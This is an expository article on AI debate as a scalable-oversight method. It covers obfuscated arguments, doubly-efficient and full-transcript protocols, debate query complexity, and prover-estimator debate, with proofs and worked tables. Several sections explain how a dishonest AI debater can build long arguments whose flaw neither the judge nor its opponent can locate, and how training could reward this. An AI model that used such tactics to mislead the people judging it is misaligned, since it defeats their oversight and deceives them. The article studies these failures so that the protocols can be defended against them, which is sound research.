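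Barnes and colleagues had already described the general form of the problem in their account of the 2019 tests. One debater proves that something exists without finding it, and the other denies this and divides the possibilities into cases. Hash collisions are another example, since some 33-byte strings must share a 32-byte hash. If a claimant denies this and sorts all pairs of strings into two groups, the challenger can prove that at least one group contains a collision but may not know which.

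The June 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows how much longer a debate can get when neither side can find the wrong branch. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that are too hard for a person to judge, and each of them breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, so the full argument has a million steps. If the challenger can point to the wrong step among the first 1,000, the claimant expands only that one and writes out 2,000 steps in all. But the claimant may have given answers to questions that neither debater can actually answer. If one of the 1,000 answers is wrong and nobody knows which, the challenger has to go through all of them, and the debate takes a million steps.

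### What the judge sees

The dishonest debater can attack the honest proof about RSA-2048 in the same words. The proof relies on a theorem and on the claim that the theorem makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater says one of these must be wrong, but it can't tell which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and another who says it probably contains one.

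Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell a sound argument from a false one, because almost every step in the false one is also correct. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have one false leaf. After checking one leaf and finding it correct, the judge should be 50.02% confident that the argument is sound. To become 99% confident, the judge would have to check 1,014 leaves and find them all correct.

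A challenger who doesn't know where the flaw is can only guess which branch to follow at each level. The table shows how rarely guessing finds the flaw if each claim has two subclaims and there is a single flaw.

| Leaves | Guesses in one descent | Chance of reaching the flaw | Descents needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%) | 710 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 (about 0.0001%) | about 727,000 |

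If a failed search counts in the claimant's favour, a claimant defending a false claim with 1,024 leaves wins 1,023 of 1,024 debates, and training would reward the model for making such a claim. The judge would do better to stop following a single branch and read 512 different leaves, which gives an even chance of finding the flaw.

Random guessing is more likely to find a flaw when an argument's conclusion can be false only if many of its claims are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,024 leaves and stays true unless at least 256 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, a random descent has at least a one-in-four chance of ending at a wrong leaf. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

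### The evidence from physics

The physics questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. Barnes had run into the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2019, when she argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. One side used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressures differed, so one pipe would squirt further. The other side pointed out that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Barnes was fairly sure the first argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

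A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted debates to be decided by one very small claim rather than by the judge's impression of two large arguments, because they expected such impressions to be less reliable in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The researchers drew three trees of dishonest arguments for the 2020 update, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to support its dishonest answer. At the early branches, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except to look at every node. As far as they could tell, dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for all the physics questions the researchers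 had been studying.

They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. One already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one of those nodes, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

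In the honest trees, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The dishonest debater doesn't have to call any leaf false, because small doubts add up. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 29%.

To reject those doubts, the judge has to be very confident about individual leaves. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted, the judge should favour the honest debater only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure the leaf is true. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, and thought this was probably too much to expect.

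Three dishonest trees and two unfinished honest ones are very little evidence. They also all come from a single subject, and the researchers who wanted to know whether such arguments were possible built them. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could do this in general. They had written some of these arguments and judged them by eye. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said the team hadn't tested this systematically. She also thought AI systems might be better than people at making such arguments.

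The researchers saw similar tactics in free-text debates. It was less clear how much the tactics helped there, because a dishonest debater could already change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

### From NEXP down to MA

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have. They had hoped that AI systems would learn shortcuts for problems with enormous arguments and could unpack only the disputed parts for the judge, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

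MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, sends Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may flip coins to decide what to check. A type of yes-or-no question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any supposed proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

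Arthur can repeat the check to make mistakes as rare as he likes. Without the coins, MA would be NP, and many researchers suspect that MA equals NP even with them. MA lies inside PSPACE, which is probably much larger.

An honest debater with polynomial time can examine only polynomially many steps. If the argument is short enough for that, the claimant can write out all of it, but otherwise the honest debater can only sample it and hope to hit a flaw. A reader of the update suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and then quote passages from each other's. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined debates running in practice, but that it doesn't get beyond the complexity class MA.

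This is an argument by analogy and doesn't set a limit on the size of a particular debate. A trustworthy argument could still be far too long for a person to read, provided it is small compared with the computing power used to train the debaters. But if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debate doesn't need to follow one branch down to a single check. Each debater can write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate human judgments can look for errors.

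Barnes and Christiano think that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may use concepts that took years to learn, and trust them because they have worked before.

AI models have a similar difficulty. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked in training. Barnes told Filan that in a debate, the model could say how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. They could then keep splitting the disputed half until they reached a single example. But a model that uses its memory efficiently won't have recorded how the rule did on each example, so neither debater would know which half to challenge.

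### Do these arguments look different?

If judges could recognize obfuscated arguments, they could reject them. The argument that RSA-2048 has no factors is easy to recognize as obfuscated, because the opponent would have to solve a famously hard problem to refute it. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would defeat a real debate.

They considered two signs that might distinguish the physics arguments from honest ones. One is that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning by which the debater reached its belief, but an honest debater may also reach a belief by intuition and then have to build a longer argument for the judge. The other is that the argument has many steps and fails if any of them is wrong, which can be true of honest arguments too. Mathematicians have also accepted false proofs for years without noticing anything odd about them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published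 a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't find the error until 1890.

One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater gave the probabilities expected from someone who knew only that the overall claim was false, and suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might not be able to justify its suspicion. A physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't, but this is hard to prove to a layperson. An argument can therefore succeed even when every expert finds it suspicious, if the judge doesn't see why.

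A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the possible error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but it may often be hard elsewhere, and debaters may be able to tell when it is hard. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, a claimant asked for the best solution to a problem can give its best so far, knowing that more work might find a better one. In most such cases, the judge could give one side more computing power and see whether the result changed. But with RSA-2048, a debater may use vastly more computing power and still have no result to show.

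### When finding no flaw is evidence

The honest debater can also argue that if its argument had a flaw, its opponent would have found it. How much this should persuade the judge depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws in arguments of that kind. In the table, the judge starts at 50%, and the opponent then finds no flaw.

| Chance that the opponent would have found a flaw | Judge's confidence that there is none |
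|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 52.6% |

For RSA-2048, the honest debater can make a good case that a competent opponent should be able to find any error in its fairly short proof, but that nobody should expect an opponent to find the factors. In physics, the honest debater may not know how likely the opponent was to find a flaw, or may know it only from having seen many similar problems. Barnes and Christiano define the problem to include only cases where the honest debater can't convince the judge of how likely that was.

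*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes to test the claimant instead. In the factoring case, the challenger secretly multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the claimant whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The copy can't tell this number from the one under debate. If it claims to know and gets the answer wrong, the challenger can show that the claimant has been asserting things it doesn't know.

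A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the claimant only if the test question was known to be about as hard as the original, an assumption the researchers didn't know how to state usefully. The post also gives problems based on hash functions for which the challenger can't easily produce a test question whose answer it knows.

It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would cause trouble in practice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports debates between people who could quote evidence and answer the judge's questions. Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in those debates, though the paper suggests watching for them on harder questions. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view, but the debaters weren't necessarily trying to make such arguments, and a model trained to win might learn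 to make them.

Researchers still treat the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways to avoid it as an area of active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the main way a debate could fail to reach the verdict that the fully expanded argument would give. Two later protocols no longer require the challenger to say which subclaim is false. In one, the challenger gives a probability for every subclaim, and in the other, from Li and colleagues, it chooses the branch at random.

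## Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step and challenging one

An obfuscated argument works because the claimant can assert things that neither debater can check. One remedy is to make the claimant write out every step and to allow only steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out what such a debate can guarantee. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, people answer at most one question per debate, however long the argument is.

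### Programs that ask people questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a language model that drafts a contract. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, and deciding whether a passage is right takes human judgment. Paying experts to read the whole document each time the model drafts one in training would cost far too much. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who drafted laws for New York State without holding elected office. A few key phrases gave him enormous power, more than the legislators who passed the laws realized. The hope is to have both a Moses and an equally skilled opponent take part in the drafting.

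The model represents the checking as a program written in ordinary language. For a contract, the program might go through every clause and decide whether it protects the client. Some steps are mechanical, such as moving on to the next clause. Others ask a yes-or-no question of an oracle, a source of answers that the program can query but not inspect. The oracle stands for human judgment. T is the number of steps in the program, and l is the length of a question.

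The debaters are AI models that predict what people would answer, and they may lie about their predictions. Only the judge questions real people, so only the judge's questions count as human work. After training, the judge no longer questions anyone, and the user trusts the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw.

In this model, the right answer is the one the program would give if people answered every question. If the lawyers reading a clause would miss its loophole, a contract with that loophole counts as correct. The debate can save human work, but it can't do better than an exhaustive human review.

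### Completeness and soundness

The claimant argues that the answer is yes, and the challenger argues that it is no. A protocol has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, a claimant who follows the protocol wins with a probability of at least c, whatever the challenger does.

- Soundness: if the right answer is no and the challenger follows the protocol, the claimant wins with a probability of at most s, whatever the claimant does.

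The number c must be above one half and s below it. The parties can then repeat the debate and take the majority verdict to make errors as rare as they like. If c is 1 and s is 0, the honest side always wins.

Both conditions must hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the honest debater must run in polynomial time. The PSPACE and NEXP results put no such limit on the honest debater, which might have to search through every possible solution to win. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge must be fast. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the problem and of a single question.

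The definition guarantees that the honest debater has an affordable way to win. It doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Halving the run or writing it all down

The first protocol is for programs that need little memory. It uses the same halving search as refereed delegation, except that the claimant writes out the whole memory at each midpoint instead of a hash, and the challenger picks the half to dispute. The judge checks the one step that remains, asking a person at most one question.

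By Theorem 5.1 of the paper, each honest debater needs time O(T log T), which means at most a fixed multiple of T log T. The judge needs O(S log T), where S is the size of the memory in bits, because there are about log T memory states to read. The honest claimant runs the program once. The honest challenger reruns both halves of the disputed interval in every round, which takes T steps in the first round, T/2 in the second, and fewer than 2T in total. The factor log T comes from keeping track of the program's position in memory. (The listing of this protocol in the paper's appendix sends the debate into the half that the challenger did not dispute, but the proof has it the right way round.)

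The second protocol, the full-transcript protocol, has no levels to descend:

1. The claimant writes down the result of every step.
2. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is right, the claimant wins.

Suppose the claimant says that a contract protects the client and lists a verdict on each of its 3,000 clauses. The challenger disputes the verdict on clause 1,412. A lawyer reads that clause, along with any definitions it relies on, and decides the debate without reading the rest of the contract.

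To prove this, we consider both cases. If the final answer is wrong, an honest challenger can run the program, compare its transcript with the claimant's, and name the first entry where they differ. Everything before that entry is right, so the entry can't follow from what it depends on, and the judge will see the error. If the claimant's transcript is correct, every entry follows, so the challenge fails whichever entry the challenger names. The written transcript also serves as the claimant's commitment.

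Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a protocol with cross-examination, although nobody questions a saved copy, because their definition also allows the judge to read only selected parts of what the debaters have written. The full-transcript protocol needs only this selective reading. By Theorem 5.3, the judge's time falls to O(l log T) and no longer depends on the size of the memory.

The table compares the two protocols for a run of 2^20 steps with a memory of 10,000 bits and questions of up to 1,000 bits. The figures are approximate.

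| | Halving the run | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant writes | 20 memory states, 200,000 bits | one bit per step, 1 million bits |
| Challenger writes | 20 bits | the location of one step and of the entries it depends on, 20,000 bits |
| Judge reads | all the memory states, 200,000 bits | the disputed step and what it depends on, 21,000 bits |
| Questions to people | at most one | at most one |

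Even one question can require a lot of reading. It has to include everything a person needs to answer it, and a clause may depend on definitions and exceptions throughout the contract. If the clause depends on half the contract, the lawyer has to read that half, and the protocol saves little.

Both proofs also assume that the debaters predict human answers perfectly. An honest challenger that mispredicts may object to a step that people would accept, and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate the models. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and whether the results would still hold if the oracle answered some questions wrongly.

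### When people give different answers

Lawyers often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous. To allow for this, the paper treats each answer as coming from a person picked at random. Every question then has some probability of getting a yes, so the transcript depends partly on chance. The halving argument in the 2018 proposal failed because of this kind of chance, as with the claim of 100 heads in a row.

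In the version for random answers, the debaters produce the transcript together, one entry at a time. The claimant first states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries on which it depends. The debaters then draw the entry:

1. The claimant gets a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the challenger, and the challenger gets one from an independent copy of the claimant. Both copies should choose at random.
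2. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose the claimant has stated a probability of 0.75, and the copies choose 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. If the second number had been 0.25, the result would have been 0.87 and the entry 0. The draw is fair if one copy honestly picks a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the result is then equally likely to be anywhere in that range, whatever the dishonest copy chose without seeing that number. A claimant who has correctly given a coin a 50% chance of heads therefore has only a 1 in 2^100 chance of getting 100 heads in a row.

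The challenger may stop the debate at any entry to dispute the probability the claimant stated. The judge then asks many people that entry's question and compares the share who say yes with the stated probability. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions are the program, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The claimant leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find such a flaw in it. If the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters about that study. The claimant wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4.

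### How robust the program has to be

The judge can only estimate a probability, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors, and a dishonest claimant can add one at every step. If a program has T steps and each probability is off by about 1/T, the errors together can change the outcome. Rounding causes the same problem in disputes over neural networks.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by putting a condition on the program. Let P[M^O(x) = 1] be the probability that program M answers yes on input x when oracle O answers its questions. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

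sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

The left side is the largest change in the program's probability of answering yes over all inputs x. The right side is K times the largest difference between the two oracles over all questions z. If no question's probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points, the program's probability of answering yes must change by less than K times 0.1 percentage points.

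The paper contrasts averages with XOR, which here is true when an odd number of people say yes. Suppose a program picks one of 1,000 people at random and returns that person's answer. If each person becomes 0.1 percentage points more likely to say yes, so does the program, and K needs to be only just above 1. If the program instead returns the XOR of all 1,000 answers, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of changing, the result changes about 43% of the time, so K is at least 430. The paper argues that asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless, since an error in one person's answer can reverse it.

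For a majority vote, K can be small or large, depending on how likely each voter is to say yes. With 1,001 voters who are each 90% likely to say yes, K is about 2.3. If each is equally likely to say yes or no, K is about 25.

Theorem 6.2 applies to any problem that a K-Lipschitz program can decide in T steps, giving the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. The honest debaters need O(K²T log T) time, and the judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and asks O(K²) questions. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so being 99% sure of the right verdict requires taking the majority result of about 130 debates.

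The number of questions depends on K but not on the length of the program. Every program with T steps meets the condition for some K proportional to T, but the judge might then need on the order of T² questions, more than the T needed to check every step. The protocol saves human work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the run, but it can still be large. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, allows a stated probability to be off by 1/(4d), and has the judge take 192d² ln 100 samples. For K = 1, the claimant's stated probability of 3/4 would have to match the raters' verdict to within 0.17 percentage points, and the judge would need about 20 million human judgments to measure it. For a run of 2^20 steps, each honest debater would also have to simulate about 80 million judgments at every step.

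The theorem is about growth rates, and a tighter proof might reduce these numbers. The current numbers can't be used to estimate the resources a debate with real raters would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version, whose constants differ from the paper's.

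### When the claimant supplies the solution

So far, both sides have started with the same instructions, but a client is more likely to ask only for a result, such as a contract or a plan to find out whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant then writes a solution and an argument that it is correct. The debaters run one of the two transcript protocols on a program that checks the solution and the argument. If no good solution exists, anything the claimant writes will fail the check, and an honest challenger can show where it fails.

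The results also extend to problems in NP and MA, with human judgment added as an oracle. The honest debater's time limit applies only once it has the solution, so the time spent finding one doesn't count.

Barnes and Christiano had already named MA as the limit of what people can trust when the debaters work in polynomial time. The full-transcript protocol stays within that limit, but it lets people judge an argument without reading all of it.

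### How many bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures the judge's work more finely. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. The bits can come from the input or from what the debaters have written. The debaters again have unlimited computing power.

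Suppose everyone knows a circuit for the function, built from AND and OR gates with two inputs each. The claimant says the output is 0. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one input is 0, so at an AND gate the claimant points to an input it says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, the challenger must show that the gate outputs 1, so it points to an input it says is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge reads.

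The circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) outputs 0 on the input 1, 0, 0, 0. The claimant points to the second OR gate. Whether the challenger then picks x₃ or x₄, the judge finds a 0, and the claimant wins. If x₄ were 1, the output would be 1, and the challenger could answer either choice of OR gate by pointing to a 1. At every gate, the side that is right either can make a choice that keeps it right or stays right whatever its opponent chooses.

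The judge reads one bit for each move and one bit of the input, so the total number of bits is the circuit's depth plus one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted this descent from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson used to study how much two parties need to tell each other.

In the full-transcript protocol, where the claimant writes out every gate's value, the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, or 23 for 2^20 gates. If the true output is 0, an honest claimant's values are all consistent, so the challenger has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, the claimant may write 1 at the output, which the challenger can point to. If the claimant writes 0 instead, at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs. Otherwise every value would be correct, from the inputs up to the output, and the output would be 1.

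| Circuit | Judge reads in the descent | Judge reads with a full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| about 2^20 gates, depth 20 | 21 bits | 23 bits |
| 2^20 gates, depth 1,024 | 1,025 bits | 23 bits |

A circuit of depth d has fewer than 2^d gates that affect its output, so the descent can never save the judge more than two bits. But it can save the debaters writing, as in the first row, where they write 20 bits in the descent and about a million in the full transcript.

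If the judge may flip coins to decide where to look and may be wrong a third of the time, the lower bound for functions that depend on all n bits of their input drops only from log₂(n) bits to log₂(n) − 3. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take, for each input bit, two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different right answers. They construct a single debate that could occur on either input by having each side play as it honestly would on the input for which its answer is right. The judge can then tell the two inputs apart only by reading that bit.

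A judge who flips coins is equivalent to a deterministic judge chosen at random. With fewer than log₂(n) − 3 reads, each deterministic judge can reach less than an eighth of the input bits. It fails to separate at least seven-eighths of the pairs and gets one input wrong in each, so the error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third. To decide whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones, a judge must read at least 20 bits without coins and 17 with them.

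### Why O(log n) bits capture PSPACE/poly

The paper's main result is that the functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length.

One half of the proof applies the full-transcript protocol to the judge's own computation. By the 2018 result, every problem in PSPACE has a debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. After that debate, the claimant writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and the challenger names one gate. If the input has 1,000 bits and the original judge's computation takes a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

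The other half starts from a judge who reads a·log₂(n) bits, for some fixed a. Such a judge can reach at most n^a positions, so most of a very long debate can't affect the verdict. The debaters can skip rounds the judge can't reach, even though later moves may depend on them, because an honest debater can imagine any reply from its opponent and carry on from there. The remaining debate has polynomial length. A table of what the judge does after reading each possible series of bits also has polynomial length, and it can serve as the advice.

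These results may be hard to sharpen. A function needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes it. If someone proved that a particular function in NP needs at least log₂(n) + 6 bits, it would follow that every circuit for that function has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that the paper cites for such functions is about 5n, so the proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

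The 23 bits in the example are used to check one logic gate, so they should not be read as 23 human judgments. The model has no oracle for human judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list adding one as an open problem. A second open problem is whether so few bits are enough when the debaters have limited computing power. A debater can easily evaluate a million gates, but for some problems in PSPACE the honest debater may need exponential time.

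### One judgment and q^d steps

The 2023 protocols save work for the judge but not for the debaters. If a claim tree has depth d and q subclaims per claim, and people can judge only the leaves, a full transcript must cover all q^d leaves. The honest claimant must write them all out even if nobody objects, and an honest challenger must check them until it finds a wrong one. With ten subclaims per claim and 50 words per leaf, the transcript grows with depth as follows.

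| Depth | Leaves | Words in the transcript | Leaves that a person judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 million | 50 million | 1 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 50 billion | 1 |

The servers in refereed delegation also have to carry out the whole computation, but the client wanted them to run that program anyway, whereas nobody wants a debate's full transcript for its own sake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls having to write it out a significant sacrifice and gives the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the debaters could expand only the points they disagree about, the reviewer might question one function, then a library that the function calls,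 and then which version of the library is installed, which a person could quickly check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to argue that whatever an AI system does should have a version that people can judge step by step. The thesis holds that a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the version that people can judge should be only polynomially longer. That could still be much longer, because squaring the number of steps is a polynomial slowdown, and it turns a million steps into a trillion. A model may have learned a rule of thumb that takes a moment to apply, while the argument that would justify the rule to a person could be as long as the data the model learned from.

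Obfuscated arguments become possible again if the claimant takes a shortcut and writes out only the model's own short argument, expanding just the step that the challenger disputes. The short argument can contain steps that neither debater knows how to check.

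## Prover-estimator debate: a probability for every subclaim

If neither debater can find the false step in an argument, a challenger who has to name it will usually lose. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The claimant then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

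The claimant is called the prover, or Alice, and the challenger is the estimator, or Bob. Alice picks the branch to follow, whereas in earlier protocols her opponent did.

### The rounds

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The system draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
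3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make it depend on the answers to the earlier ones, for example by saying that if the first is true, the second must be false.
4. The system draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregation rule. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, she gains when the result is yes and loses when it is no. If she said it was too high, the reverse applies.
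5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate moves to that subclaim.
6. At a leaf, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gave the current claim a probability p, and the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice's reward is the round's weight times (result − p) if she said "too low", or the round's weight times (p − result) if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weights grow at each level, so the leaf counts most.

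At the leaf, the system puts the question to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, as in cross-examination.

### One round with three subclaims

Suppose Alice claims that a software change is safe to release. She gives three subclaims, each that a different set of tests shows the change is safe, and the aggregation rule is a majority vote. All three subclaims are true, and the judge can check any of them. The initial reward is 1/4, the round has a weight of 1/2, and the leaf has a weight of 1. Alice always says that Bob's probability is too low. The table shows her average reward for four ways Bob might play, assuming he treats the subclaims as independent.

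| Bob's probability for the claim | For each subclaim | Start | Round | Leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 43.3% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 43.3% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Bob does best by telling the truth. In the second row, he doubts the claim but accepts the evidence for it. Three subclaims at 90% each make a majority 97.2% likely, so Alice gains from the gap between 97.2% and 40%. In the third row, his probabilities are consistent, since 43.3% for each subclaim makes a majority 40% likely, but he loses heavily at the leaf. In the last row, he becomes more doubtful further down the tree. Alice loses the round, but her gain at the leaf is larger because the leaf has a higher weight.

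### Why Bob needn't find the flaw

To support the earlier false claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to its square root, Alice splits the possible factors into three ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The rule for combining these three subclaims is AND. Exactly one range contains a factor, but to both debaters each range seems equally likely to be the one.

Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. He gives each range a two-thirds chance of having no factor and adds that exactly one range has a factor. Every draw from these probabilities therefore contains one false subclaim, so the AND of the subclaims is always false, as he predicted.

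Alice must now pick a range and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she is right two times in three and gains 1/3 each time. The third time, she loses 2/3, so on average she gains nothing. If she splits the range into three again, Bob gives each part a 1 in 9 chance of containing the factor. They can continue until the range is a single number, which the judge checks by division.

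This uncertainty helped the claimant when the challenger had to name the false branch, but now it helps the estimator, because Alice can't earn a reward unless she knows more than Bob's probabilities reflect. If she had secretly known the factor, she could have picked a range that didn't contain it and gained 1/3 every time.

For less tidy arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities and repeats the process until no such test works. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, so a fairly small circuit can store them all.

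Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him in some other way.

### Stability and provability

When Alice is honest, the problem is instead that Bob can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims, and these small doubts add up, as they did in the physics arguments. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend on very precise probabilities.

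The original condition is called (ε, ρ)-stability. Let M be the aggregation rule and p the true probabilities of the subclaims, each 0 or 1. Let p′ be any other probabilities that differ from p by less than ε for every subclaim, whatever the answers to the earlier ones. The decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if, for every such p′,

|P_p[M = 1] − P_p′[M = 1]| < ρε,

where ε is between 0 and 1/2 and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, changing each subclaim's probability by less than 10 percentage points must change the claim's probability by less than 5.

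| Rule | True subclaims | Largest change in the claim | (0.1, 1/2)-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | all three | 2.8 points | yes |
| Majority of three | two | 19 points | no |
| AND of three | all three | 27.1 points | no |

Combining subclaims by majority vote helps only if the majority is larger than it needs to be. Requiring every subclaim to be true (an AND) fails even with three subclaims, and the uncertainty grows with each added step.

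The July 2026 version of the paper reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of the preprint's definition of stability. The definition doesn't cover cases where Bob's doubts about different subclaims are linked. Suppose three subclaims are true, but Bob says there is a 10% chance that two of them, picked at random, are false. He then gives each subclaim only a 6.7% chance of being false, but gives a majority vote of the three a 10% chance of being wrong. The old definition excludes this case because, if one subclaim turns out false, Bob's probability that the next one is true drops to 50%, a far larger change than the 10 points allowed.

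The corrected condition, ρ-stability, looks only at each subclaim's overall probability. If g is the list of correct answers, then for any probabilities Bob gives,

P[M(z) ≠ M(g)] ≤ ρ · max_i P[z_i ≠ g_i],

where z is a list of answers drawn from those probabilities. The doubt about the claim may be at most ρ times the largest doubt about any subclaim. In the three cases in the table, the smallest possible ρ is 1.5, 2 and 3. This number is the fractional block sensitivity on which Li and colleagues base their protocol.

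ρ can stay small for large votes. It is 4 for a majority vote over 300 subclaims when 200 of them are true, but 300 for an AND of 300 true subclaims.

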